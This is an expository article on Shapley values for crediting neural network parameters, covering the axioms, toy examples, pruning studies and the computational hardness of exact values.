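# Shapley values for neural network parameters: sampling estimates and gradient approximations

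## Dividing a network's performance among its parts

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) as part of cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what players can achieve in groups and how they might share the proceeds. The players can be people or firms, but the mathematics does not require them to be. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) sort the rule's uses in explaining machine learning models by whether the credit goes to the features of an input, the examples in the training data, or the elements of the model itself. In the last case, the rule divides a trained neural network's performance among its parts.

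A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through many simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that multiply the signals along the way, and training adjusts them. A neuron adds up the signals that reach it and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In networks for images, a filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight moves slightly. Training algorithms use the gradient to decide which way to adjust the weights. Researchers can also use it to estimate, with little computation, the effect of removing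 a weight.

### Crediting parameters instead of inputs

Stier (2024) observes in *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that most applications of Shapley values to neural networks still concern input features. Van Batenburg (2025) gives a small example in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. He divides a black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels into quarters, paints different combinations of them black, which gives sixteen possible pictures, and runs a classifier on the results. The classifier is the same in every run, and the quarters' Shapley values explain its output only for the original picture.

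Crediting parameters instead means keeping the inputs intact and removing parts of the model. Ghorbani and Zou disable some of a network's filters, leave all other weights at their trained values, and measure the network's performance on test images without retraining it. A filter's score then describes its role across a whole dataset or any chosen subset.

Ghorbani and Zou reject the shortcut of treating one layer's neurons as inputs to the rest of the network and applying a feature method to them, because the scores leave out interactions with neurons in other layers. An interaction is the difference between neurons' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. In a deep network, much of what a neuron does depends on neurons before and after it.

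### The Shapley value

The definition uses four terms. A *player* is the unit that receives credit: a single weight, a neuron, a filter, a layer or another group of parameters. A *coalition* is a subset of the players that stays in the network when all the others are removed. The *payoff* v(S) is a measurement of the network with only coalition S left in it, such as its accuracy, its negative loss or one of its outputs. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S that does not include it is the change in payoff when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

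Marginal contributions can be negative, because adding a part to some groups of other parts can lower the network's performance. Stier, who treats structural elements of networks as players, notes that payoffs do not always rise as players join, but finds that they are usually close to monotonic.

A player generally has a different marginal contribution to each coalition, so a single score requires some way of averaging. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the average through a thought experiment. Let the players arrive one by one in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and give each player the change in payoff at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is the expected amount. Write n for the number of players and P(i) for the set of players who arrive before i. Then

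φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [ v(P(i) ∪ {i}) − v(P(i)) ].

The other common form is a sum over coalitions. With N for the set of all players and s for the number of players in S,

φ(i) = the sum, over all S ⊆ N∖{i}, of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The two formulas agree, which can be shown by counting the orders in which the players before i are exactly the members of a coalition S that excludes i. The members of S can arrive in s! sequences, then i arrives, and the remaining n − s − 1 players can follow in (n − s − 1)! sequences. The marginal contribution of i to S therefore occurs s!(n − s − 1)! times in the sum over orders, and collecting equal terms gives the second formula. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on fast estimation, also describes the weights as counts of the orderings in which each coalition appears.

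These factors vary between coalitions, but *ShapleyOG* (2026), another paper on estimation, points out that they give every coalition size the same total weight. With three players, the factor is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players. Equivalently, player i is equally likely to arrive at any position in a random order. Nearly empty networks therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, even though only the nearly complete ones resemble anything that training produced.

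### Four properties that single it out

Other averages are possible, and the usual argument for choosing the Shapley value is a uniqueness theorem. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties and states that the Shapley value is the only rule assigning one number to each player that has all four.

A **null player**, one that doesn't change the payoff of any coalition it joins, has value zero. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a neuron whose parameters are all zero. This condition is much stronger than finding that the full network performs equally well without the part, because it must hold for every coalition.

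**Symmetry.** Two players have equal values if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither gives the same payoff. For example, two identical filters whose outputs enter the next layer through identical weights have equal values, regardless of the order in which they are numbered.

Shapley values are **linear**, meaning that if a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's value is the sum of its two values. Accuracy on a test set is an average over examples, so a filter's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual examples. Ghorbani and Zou imagine several hospitals that are not allowed to share patient data. Each can compute the values on its own patients, and adding up the results gives the values for the combined measure. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses a whole output as the payoff, such as a batch of 32 generated faces, so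 each neural unit's value is an array of the same shape. Linearity concerns only sums of payoffs, so it holds even if the network is nonlinear.

**Efficiency** means that the values of all players sum to the payoff of the full network, v(N), minus that of the empty one, v(∅). Game theorists usually set v(∅) = 0, so the sum is v(N), which is how Ghorbani and Zou write it. For networks, v(∅) can matter. A classifier with ten equally common classes and all its filters disabled may still reach 10% accuracy by always giving the same answer, in which case the filters' values sum to the full network's accuracy minus that 10%.

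These four axioms are enough to determine every player's value. Suppose the payoff is 1 when the coalition contains all of a nonempty set T of players, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null players and have value zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they have equal values, and by efficiency these sum to 1. Each member of T therefore has value 1 divided by the size of T. Every payoff function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such payoffs, one for each nonempty T, so linearity fixes the values for every such function.

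Shapley's 1953 list had three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives as symmetry, linearity and a version of efficiency that also covers null players. Under this version, if players outside a set T never affect any payoff, the values of the players in T sum to v(T). According to Stier, Shapley also assumed that splitting a coalition into two groups never increases its total worth. Networks with redundant parts violate this assumption, but the argument above doesn't use it.

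Symmetry is needed, although it looks like the most dispensable property. Without it, one could fix a single order of arrival and credit each player with its marginal contribution in that order. This rule satisfies the other three properties, but the credit depends on an arbitrary choice of who comes first. Lundberg and Lee, whose 2017 paper made Shapley values popular for explaining predictions, claimed that symmetry followed from another property in their own list, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample.

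*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that for any given game, it is enough to apply the properties to its subgames and their sums and differences. For a network, a subgame is the same network with some of its parts permanently removed. The result largely answers the objection that the theorem covers all conceivable games, while an engineer has one network and one payoff.

### Two small networks with known values

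The first example, the product example, is the network f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1. One can picture an input of 1 that passes through w1 and then w2 on one path and through w3 on another. The payoff is the output f, and removing a weight means setting it to zero. Three players form eight coalitions:

| Weights kept | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0·0 + 0 | 0 |
| w1 | 2·0 + 0 | 0 |
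| w2 | 0·3 + 0 | 0 |
| w3 | 0·0 + 1 | 1 |
| w1, w2 | 2·3 + 0 | 6 |
| w1, w3 | 2·0 + 1 | 1 |
| w2, w3 | 0·3 + 1 | 1 |
| w1, w2, w3 | 2·3 + 1 | 7 |

The six orders of arrival then give these marginal contributions:

| Order of arrival | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| w1, w3, w2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| w2, w1, w3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| w2, w3, w1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| w3, w1, w2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
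| w3, w2, w1 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 1, and they sum to the payoff of 7. The subset form gives the same result. For w1, the marginal contributions to the empty coalition, to {w2}, to {w3} and to {w2, w3} are 0, 6, 0 and 6. Their weighted sum is (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·6 + (1/6)·0 + (1/3)·6 = 3. Although w2 is larger than w1, the two have equal Shapley values because neither weight adds to the payoff without the other. This game has only eight coalitions, but the number doubles with each additional player, so computing exact values is infeasible for networks of realistic size.

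The second example, the saturating example, is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) with weights 2 and 6. For positive weights, the output grows with their sum until it reaches 1 and then stays there. With both weights at zero, the output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. With w1 alone it is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, with w2 alone 1 − ReLU(−5) = 1, and with both 1 − ReLU(−7) = 1. Whichever weight is added first contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. Each is added first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values are 1/2. The weight of 6 has the same Shapley value as the weight of 2 because either weight alone saturates the output.

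### Why removing one part at a time is not enough

A way to score a part with much less computation is to remove only that part from the network and record the loss of payoff, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), called its leave-one-out effect. It needs only one extra measurement per player and is probably what many people mean by "importance".

In the product example, the leave-one-out effects are 7 − 1 = 6 for w1, 7 − 1 = 6 for w2 and 7 − 6 = 1 for w3. They sum to 13, although the payoff is only 7, because the product w1·w2 is worth 6 and that full amount is counted for both w1 and w2. In the saturating example, the effects are 1 − 1 = 0 for both weights, so none of the payoff of 1 is assigned to either. Deleting both weights because their effects are zero would reduce the output to 0.

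Leave-one-out errors are smaller when the parts overlap less. Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate their survey with a three-player game in which the full coalition earns 25. With their payoffs, the leave-one-out effects are 2, 4 and 7, which sum to only 13, while the Shapley values are about 5.3, 8.3 and 11.3 and sum to the full 25.

Leave-one-out effects can divide credit badly even when they have the right sum, so rescaling them to that sum would not solve the problem. Shapley's 1967 paper contains a market in which some traders own a left glove, others own a right glove, and only a complete pair sells, for one dollar. With one left glove and two right ones, removing the left glove loses the dollar, while removing either right glove loses nothing because the other is still there. The effects are 1, 0 and 0, which sum to the payoff but give the right gloves no credit, even though the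 left glove is worthless without one. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the owner of the left glove and 1/6 for each owner of a right one, so the scarce part gets the most credit and the interchangeable parts still get some. A network with two duplicate filters and a later neuron that requires a signal from either of them has the same structure.

All these failures occur because a leave-one-out effect depends on a single coalition, the one that contains every other player. In that coalition, a part with a working substitute appears to contribute nothing, and a part that completes a group appears to produce the group's whole output. Averaging over coalitions also includes cases where the substitute is missing or the group is incomplete.

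Unlike a leave-one-out effect, a Shapley value does not predict the result of a particular deletion. Removing w1 from the product example lowers the payoff by 6, but its Shapley value is 3; for someone who plans to delete only that weight, 6 is the right number. The average also hides the individual contributions behind it. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that harm performance when only one of them is present. Suppose the payoff is 0 with neither neuron, −1 with one and 1 with both. The first to arrive contributes −1 and the second contributes 2, so each neuron has a value of 1/2. Each weight in the saturating example also has a value of 1/2, although there either weight alone produces the full payoff. The leave-one-out effect is 2 for each neuron and 0 for each weight.

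## What counts as a player and what counts as removing it

A weight has no Shapley value until someone has decided which units are the players, what happens to a player that is absent, and which number to measure. The product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1, shows how much depends on these decisions:

| Players | Removing a weight means | Payoff | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
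| w1, w2, w3 | setting it to 0 | f | 3, 3, 1 |
| w1, w2, w3 | returning it to 1 | f | 2, 3, 0 |
| w1, w2, w3 | setting it to 0 | 1 if f is at least 6, otherwise 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| w1, w2, w3 | setting it to 0 | 1 if f is at least 7, otherwise 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| {w1, w2} as one player, w3 | setting it to 0 | f | 6, 1 |

In the second row, training is assumed to start with all three weights at 1, and removing a weight returns it to that value. The payoff then rises from 1·1 + 1 = 2 to 7, so the values sum to 5, and w3 gets nothing because training never moved it. In the next two rows, the payoff depends only on whether the output reaches a pass mark. When the mark rises from 6 to 7, the value of w3 rises from zero to equal that of each of the other two weights. All five rows are correct answers to different questions about the same three weights.

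### From lesions to neurons and experts

The idea of scoring a network's parts this way came from neuroscience, where researchers have long damaged parts of a nervous system to find out what they do. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned the classical practice of making one lesion at a time and argued that even simple neuronal systems require an analysis of several simultaneous lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) presented such a method, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The players are the elements of the system, a lesion removes an element, and the payoff is the system's performance with the remaining elements intact.

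Early versions needed the performance under every combination of lesions, or an approximation of it, which restricted them to small systems. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), a sequel by the same five researchers, introduced variants that required less computation and applied them to networks of up to 100 elements that steered simulated agents searching for food.

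*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to data from real animals. Other biologists had destroyed sensory neurons of a small worm with a laser and measured how often it then reached a chemical attractant, minus how often it reached a control spot. Each experiment either spared or destroyed both neurons of a pair, so the players were eight pairs, and credit could not be divided within a pair. The biologists had tested 31 of the 256 combinations, and a fitted model predicted the results of the others. The same pair was the most important for all four attractants reported. Another pair had a negative value, meaning that the worms did better on average without it. This fits later evidence that the pair helps them avoid toxic chemicals.

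*Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value* (Leon, 2014) applied Shapley values to pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller. The procedure can remove several low-valued elements at once and fine-tunes the network after each removal. On a handful of small problems, the final networks had at most four hidden neurons.

Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies*, tested pruning on larger problems. Their main network learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had one hidden layer of 40 neurons, which were the players. A coalition's payoff was its accuracy, without retraining, minus that of the network with no hidden neurons. In each round, they estimated the values, removed the lowest-valued neurons as long as these values summed to less than 0.2, and trained the smaller network for two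 more passes through the data. For comparison, they also removed neurons at random or by the size of their incoming weights. They repeated every experiment twenty times.

With more than about twelve neurons left, almost all the methods performed alike. Below that, pruning by Shapley value kept accuracy higher than either alternative. The smallest networks that stayed above 90% accuracy had 8 neurons on average. A more cautious limit of 0.1 reduced this to 7 but took 59 passes through the data instead of 44. Experiments on text classification gave similar results.

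The extra training makes these results hard to interpret as a test of the scores. Stier and colleagues estimated the values without further training after removing neurons, but judged them on networks that were trained again, and they suggest that the surviving neurons compensate for the removed ones. In the later dissertation, Stier concludes that the choice of scoring method makes almost no difference while a network has far more parameters than it needs. Choosing at random or by weight size is then preferable because it is much faster, and Shapley values might be more useful for larger units.

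Efficiency and symmetry don't depend on Shapley's assumption that splitting a coalition never increases its worth, so they still hold for accuracy, which violates it. The 2018 paper also raises an unnecessary concern that they no longer follow. Efficiency holds because the marginal contributions in any order of arrival sum to v(N) − v(∅), as the intermediate payoffs cancel. Symmetry holds because coalitions of equal size have equal weight.

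*Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, which shares an author with the 2004 paper, revives multi-perturbation analysis for three modern kinds of network. The smallest is again a digit classifier, with up to 200 hidden neurons. The researchers trained some versions with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and found that it made the networks depend on a few neurons. Removing the 40 highest-valued of the 200 neurons reduced the regularised networks to guessing, while the unregularised ones still reached 50% accuracy. Removing the other 160 instead did not harm the regularised networks and slightly harmed the unregularised ones. The size of a neuron's weights predicted its value well in networks trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, but hardly at all in unregularised networks with about 50 neurons, just enough for the task.

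Their second network, the language model Mixtral 8x7B, has 56 billion parameters by the study's count, but only 256 players. The players are its experts, which are blocks of weights. Each layer has eight experts, and the model uses two of them for any given piece of text. Even so, sampling 1,000 random orders took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing a single expert in an early layer cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, whereas removing all seven others in that layer made no significant difference. The researchers then used Shapley values computed on simple arithmetic to prune the model for school mathematics problems, on which it scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-valued experts lowered the score by 14%, about as much as removing one high-valued expert, and removing the 40 highest-valued experts lowered it to zero.

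The third network generates pictures of faces, and its players are 1,987 filters, each with a separate value for every pixel. Early filters mostly affect the large features of a face and later ones its edges and textures, the reverse of the usual arrangement in networks that classify images. The team also grouped filters whose values formed similar maps and removed them a group at a time. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed ones. A filter's pixel-by-pixel values describe what it contributes to a picture, but they do not predict what the remaining filters will produce without it.

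Other researchers have chosen different players. Ghorbani and Zou score the filters of image classifiers. In language models, the players may be whole layers or the attention heads that move information between positions in a text. They may also be components of a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model, or the changes that fine-tuning makes to individual weights.

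### A group is worth more or less than its members

Adding up the Shapley values of small units does not generally give the value of the larger unit they form. Take the network f = w1·[1 − ReLU(1 − w2 − w3)] with w1 = 1 and both w2 and w3 greater than 1, and let removal mean setting a weight to zero. The bracket is 1 if at least one of w2 and w3 is present and 0 if both are removed, so the output is 1 when w1 and at least one of the others are present, and 0 otherwise.

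With three players, w1 completes the working network unless it is added first, so its value is 2/3. The weight w2 completes it only in the order w1, w2, w3, and w3 only in the order w1, w3, w2, so each has a value of 1/6. If w2 and w3 are merged into one player, the network needs both remaining players, and each has a value of 1/2. Merging therefore raises the pair's total value from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowers w1's from 2/3 to 1/2, although the network has not changed.

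Merging can also lower a group's total value. If f = w1·w2·w3 with all weights equal to 1, each weight has a value of 1/3, so w2 and w3 together have 2/3. Merging them into one player reduces their value to 1/2 and raises w1's to 1/2.

The building blocks behind the uniqueness theorem show when a group's value equals the sum of its members' separate values. Consider a payoff of 1 that requires all t members of a set T, and a group that contains k of them, with k at least 1. As separate players, these k members have values that sum to k/t. Merging the group leaves T with t − k + 1 players, so the group's value is 1/(t − k + 1). The two are equal only if (k − 1)(t − k) = 0, which means the group contains exactly one member of T or all of them. Every payoff with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such blocks, so a group's value must equal the sum of its members' values if no joint effect involves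 two or more members together with an outsider. In the product example, w1 and w2 meet this condition, and merging them gives a value of 6, the sum of their separate values of 3 each.

In a trained network, the weights of a filter usually work together and with weights in other layers, so the sum of their Shapley values is usually not the filter's value. Likewise, the values of a layer's experts usually don't add up to the layer's value. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* averages the values of the experts in each layer and finds that arithmetic depends heavily on the middle layers. An analysis with the 32 layers as players could rank them differently. The choice of player should depend on the decision at hand, since someone who can only delete whole filters has little use for the values of single weights.

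### Ways to remove a part

The simplest form of removal, and the most common in the studies above, is setting a weight or a neuron's output to zero. The Shapley values then divide up the difference in performance between the trained network and the same network with all those parts set to zero. But zero is not always neutral. Suppose a filter outputs 5 for every image, which carries no information about the image. Later layers have adjusted to receiving that 5, so setting it to zero may ruin their calculations, and the filter would then get a high value for supplying a constant.

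Removing a filter can mean fixing its output at its average over a set of images. A filter with constant output is then a null player, and the Shapley values measure how much the network's performance depends on how each filter's output varies from image to image. The values also depend on which images are averaged.

If every path from input to output passes through a layer, zeroing the entire layer makes the output independent of the input, so the layer appears indispensable even if it does very little. Many modern networks have connections that carry the signal around each layer, so the rest of the network can still work without it. For networks that lack these connections, Stier describes a rewiring step that joins the neighbours of a removed part directly to each other. The Shapley value then measures what the layer adds compared with a direct connection.

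A milder form of removal keeps the weight but stores it with fewer digits. The empty coalition is then the complete model at low precision, and the values show where extra precision improves performance, which is useful for shrinking language models. They do not show which weights matter, because a weight that the coarse format stores exactly has a value of zero, however much the model depends on it.

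To study fine-tuning, one can return a weight to its value before fine-tuning, as in the second row of the table above. The Shapley values then divide the improvement due to fine-tuning, while v(∅) reflects the abilities the model already had. This measures how much the change in each weight contributes to the finished model. Freezing the weight and repeating the fine-tuning is a different experiment, because the other weights can compensate. It tests whether training needed to be able to change that weight.

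The same distinction applies to retraining in general. Stier proposes a payoff for comparing network designs that treats each coalition as a separate design and scores it by the lowest training loss it can reach. A part then has a large value if no other part can learn to replace it. In the product example, retraining could raise w3 to 7 and make the product unnecessary, so the value of w1 would reveal little about its present role. Retraining each of thousands of coalitions is also impractical for all but very small networks, and Stier does not test the proposal.

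### Networks that nobody trained

Most of these coalitions are networks that no one trained or would ever use. Training adjusted all the weights to work together, so if half of the neurons in one layer are silenced, the next layer may receive sums far outside the range that occurred in training, and its output can be more or less arbitrary. All coalition sizes count equally, so in the 2018 experiment a quarter of the weight in each neuron's value falls on coalitions of fewer than ten of the 40 neurons. It is unclear why the behaviour of such heavily damaged networks should determine how important a neuron is in the intact one.

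Stier and colleagues acknowledge that some subsets of a network's parts may not be meaningful. They point to an extension of cooperative games by the economist Roger Myerson in which only players who are connected to each other can cooperate. This would exclude coalitions whose members cannot pass signals to one another, but not a fully connected coalition that receives signals of an unfamiliar size.

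When the payoff is accuracy, nearly empty networks may do less damage than they seem to. If a network performs at chance until 30 of its 40 neurons are present, the first 30 neurons added contribute roughly nothing and the last ten account for all the gain in accuracy. The nearly empty networks then lower every neuron's value without changing the ranking much. This argument fails if the payoff varies erratically among the broken networks, as it can when the payoff is the loss.

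Another reply is to give more weight to nearly complete networks. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) prune neurons with an index akin to the Shapley value, which they adapt with a procedure similar to dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. Suppose that when we score one weight in the product example, each of the others stays with probability q. The average marginal contribution of w1 is then 6q, because w1 adds 6 if w2 is present and nothing otherwise. At q = 0.9, the three scores are 5.4, 5.4 and 1. These scores reflect networks close to the complete one, but they violate efficiency because they sum to 11.8 instead of 7. As q approaches 1, they approach the leave-one-out effects of 6, 6 and 1.

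Another option is to make the partial networks less strange. Replacing a part's output with its average, reducing its precision or undoing its updates keeps it closer to a working state than setting it to zero does. Dropout also trains a network to work with neurons missing. For existing networks, changing the form of removal seems the better remedy, provided that the new values still measure what one wants to know. Values based on zeroing still accurately describe how a trained network behaves under damage, including severe damage, but they are doubtful as explanations of how the undamaged network works.

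### What the payoff measures

Accuracy counts only the examples a network classifies correctly, so a filter that makes every correct answer more certain without changing any answer gets no credit. The loss reflects such changes, but the usual classification loss has no upper limit. A network with most of its parts missing can be confidently wrong, which makes the loss very large, and a few such coalitions may dominate a filter's average. Stier and colleagues preferred accuracy because it is bounded.

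Stier also shows that if the payoff lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for the empty network, no player among n can have a value below −(n − 1)/n, which limits how harmful a part can appear. This is because a player arrives first in 1/n of the orders, where it cannot lower the payoff from 0, and in any other position it can lower the payoff by at most 1.

A narrower payoff, such as the recall of one class, can reveal roles that an overall score hides. The recall of a class is the share of its examples that the network labels correctly. Because the number of examples is fixed, recall is an average over them, and linearity applies to it as it does to accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is. If fours and nines are equally common, a neuron with a value of 0.03 for the recall of fours and −0.03 for the recall of nines therefore has a value of zero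 for accuracy on these two digits.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* found that some neurons in unregularised networks helped with some digits and hurt with others, and that recognising similar-looking digits, such as 4 and 9, relied on similar sets of neurons. Linearity does not extend to some common measures, such as precision, the share of the network's positive answers that are correct. The denominator of precision changes with the coalition, so averaging values over examples does not give the value for precision.

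A single output is a natural payoff for explaining one prediction, but tasks with longer answers require a carefully chosen scoring rule. To score Mixtral's arithmetic, the researchers counted how many digits they would have to change, insert or delete to correct an answer. Squared error would have penalized a wrong digit in the millions place far more than one in the units place, so the experts' values would have reflected mostly the leading digits.

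The payoff can measure something other than the network's success. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, add slight noise to an input and use the resulting change in loss as the payoff. Neurons with high values are responsible for the network's sensitivity to noise, and the team searches for inputs that activate as many of them as possible to expose errors. They also mention another group that studied backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model through poisoned training data. That group used the attack's success rate as the payoff, so the neurons with the highest values were the ones to remove.

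## Why exact values need exponentially many evaluations

Each player is either in the network or out of it, so n players form 2^n coalitions. Each coalition needs its own run on the evaluation data. The table is based on one second per run.

| Players | Coalitions | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |
| 17,216 | about 3.4 × 10^5182 | about 10^5175 years |

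The last row is for Inception-v3, an image classifier in which Ghorbani and Zou score 17,216 filters. At this rate, computing exact values for even the 40 hidden neurons in Stier and colleagues' digit classifier would take more than 34,000 years.

Summing over coalitions is already the faster of the two definitions to compute. Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, state that exact values take factorial time, which is the time needed for the other definition, where one goes through every order of arrival. Twenty players have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders but only about a million coalitions, and the payoffs of those coalitions are enough to compute all twenty values.

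Ancona, Öztireli and Gross consider exact computation infeasible for more than 15 to 20 units in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020), and put the limit at 20 to 25 input features in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019). The limit depends only weakly on how long one evaluation takes. If all the players are in one layer, only the later layers have to run again for each coalition, but even a hundredfold speed-up makes room for only six or seven more players.

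Skipping some coalitions doesn't work either, because every payoff has a nonzero weight in every player's value. Suppose the payoff of {w1, w2} in the product example were 12 instead of 6 and the others stayed the same. The values of w1 and w2 would rise from 3 to 4, and the value of w3 would fall from 1 to −1, although w3 is not in that coalition. Exact values therefore require measuring all 2^n payoffs, unless something else is known about them.

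### One neuron is hard enough

However, an algorithm that reads the network's weights might avoid most of the evaluations. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can do this for networks in general, and a single neuron is enough to show why.

A threshold neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If all its inputs are 1, all its weights are positive, and removing a weight means setting it to zero, the neuron is a weighted voting game in which each weight is a number of votes and the threshold is the quota. A weight's Shapley value is then the fraction of all orders of adding the weights in which adding that weight brings the total up to the threshold.

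These values can change abruptly in ways that are hard to predict from the weights. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui) gives a family of examples. With weights 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 16, any two of the large weights are enough and one is too few, so the weight of 1 never matters and its value is zero. If we add another weight of 10 and raise the threshold to 21, any three of the five weights reach the threshold and no two do, so all five, including the weight of 1, have a value of 1/5.

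A small weight matters only if some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold, and finding such combinations is a famously hard problem. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 sum to 22, and exactly two subsets of them sum to half of that, {3, 8} and {5, 6}. If a neuron has these four weights, an extra weight of 1 and a threshold of 12, the extra weight changes the output only when it joins a coalition with a sum of 11. Its marginal contribution is therefore 1 for those two coalitions and 0 for all others. Each of the two has the factor 2!·2!/5! = 1/30, so the Shapley value is 2/30. Multiplying this value by 30 gives the number of subsets that sum to 11, so a fast way to compute the Shapley value would also be a fast way to count those subsets.

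Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, used this construction to prove that computing exact Shapley values in weighted voting games is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find, like the subsets above. Deciding whether such a solution exists is a problem in the class NP, and counting the solutions is a problem in #P. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and *Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on the Shapley values of network inputs, notes that researchers regard #P as even harder than NP.

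Simpler questions about the same neuron are also hard. Matsui and Matsui show that deciding whether the smallest weight ever changes the output, and so whether its Shapley value is nonzero, is NP-complete. So is deciding whether the two largest weights have different Shapley values. The difficulty of testing for zero makes a fast method that always comes within, say, 10% of the true value very unlikely, because such a method would return zero exactly when the true value is zero. Random sampling can meet the weaker goal of a small absolute error with high probability.

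Ranking this neuron's weights by Shapley value is much easier than computing the values, because a larger weight never has a smaller value. This rule fails in deeper networks. For example, if f = w1·w2 + w3 with w1 = 10, w2 = 0.1 and w3 = 2, then w1 has a Shapley value of only 1/2, while w3 has a value of 2.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness results to networks of sigmoid units, which replace the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. The players here are input features, and the proof builds networks that imitate voting games. It shows that exact values cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = co-NP, which most computer scientists consider false. This holds even under the simplest definition of a missing feature, which replaces it with a fixed reference value. The result is also relevant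 to parameters. When the reference value is zero, removing a feature has the same effect as removing all the weights that lead out of it, so the feature's Shapley value equals the value of that group of weights.

These are all worst-case results. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out an algorithm that is fast for every network, but they do not prove that exact values are hard to compute for any particular trained network. Inception-v3 might have some structure that makes them easy to compute, though there is no obvious reason to expect it.

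### Small whole-number weights

Voting games are an exception when all the weights are small whole numbers. Many coalitions then have the same total weight, so an algorithm can count them without listing each one. Matsui and Matsui describe a method based on dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones.

To score weight i, the algorithm builds a table that counts the coalitions of the other weights by size and sum, for sums below the threshold. It starts with the empty coalition and adds the weights one at a time. Each new weight can join any coalition already counted, which raises the size by one and the sum by that weight. The algorithm then takes the coalitions whose sum would reach the threshold if weight i joined, multiplies the number of each size by the Shapley factor for that size, and adds the results.

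The number of steps for one weight grows as n² times the threshold. Matsui and Matsui report a calculation for the US Electoral College, treated as a game with 51 players and a threshold of 270 votes. The game has about 2 × 10^15 coalitions, but an ordinary 1990s workstation computed the values in a few minutes. The largest state, with 54 of the 538 votes, had a value of 0.108, slightly more than its share of the votes.

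For a neuron with 100 weights between 1 and 15, the threshold is at most 1,500, and the method takes on the order of 15 million steps per weight. But every extra binary digit of precision doubles the possible threshold. With weights of 24 binary digits, the precision of a standard 32-bit number, the method takes about 17 trillion steps per weight. Its speed on small weights doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the difficult cases have weights with many digits.

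In a whole network, one neuron's output can feed several others. The sums in those neurons then vary together, so the table may need an entry for every combination of sums, which would make it far too large for anything like a modern network.

### Payoffs made of a few products

Other exceptions come from the form of the payoff. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that when input features vary independently, computing their Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This suggests looking for payoffs whose average is easy to compute. A sum is one example, because its average is the sum of its terms' averages. A threshold neuron's average output over random coalitions is harder to compute, because it is the share of coalitions that reach the threshold, and finding that share requires counting them.

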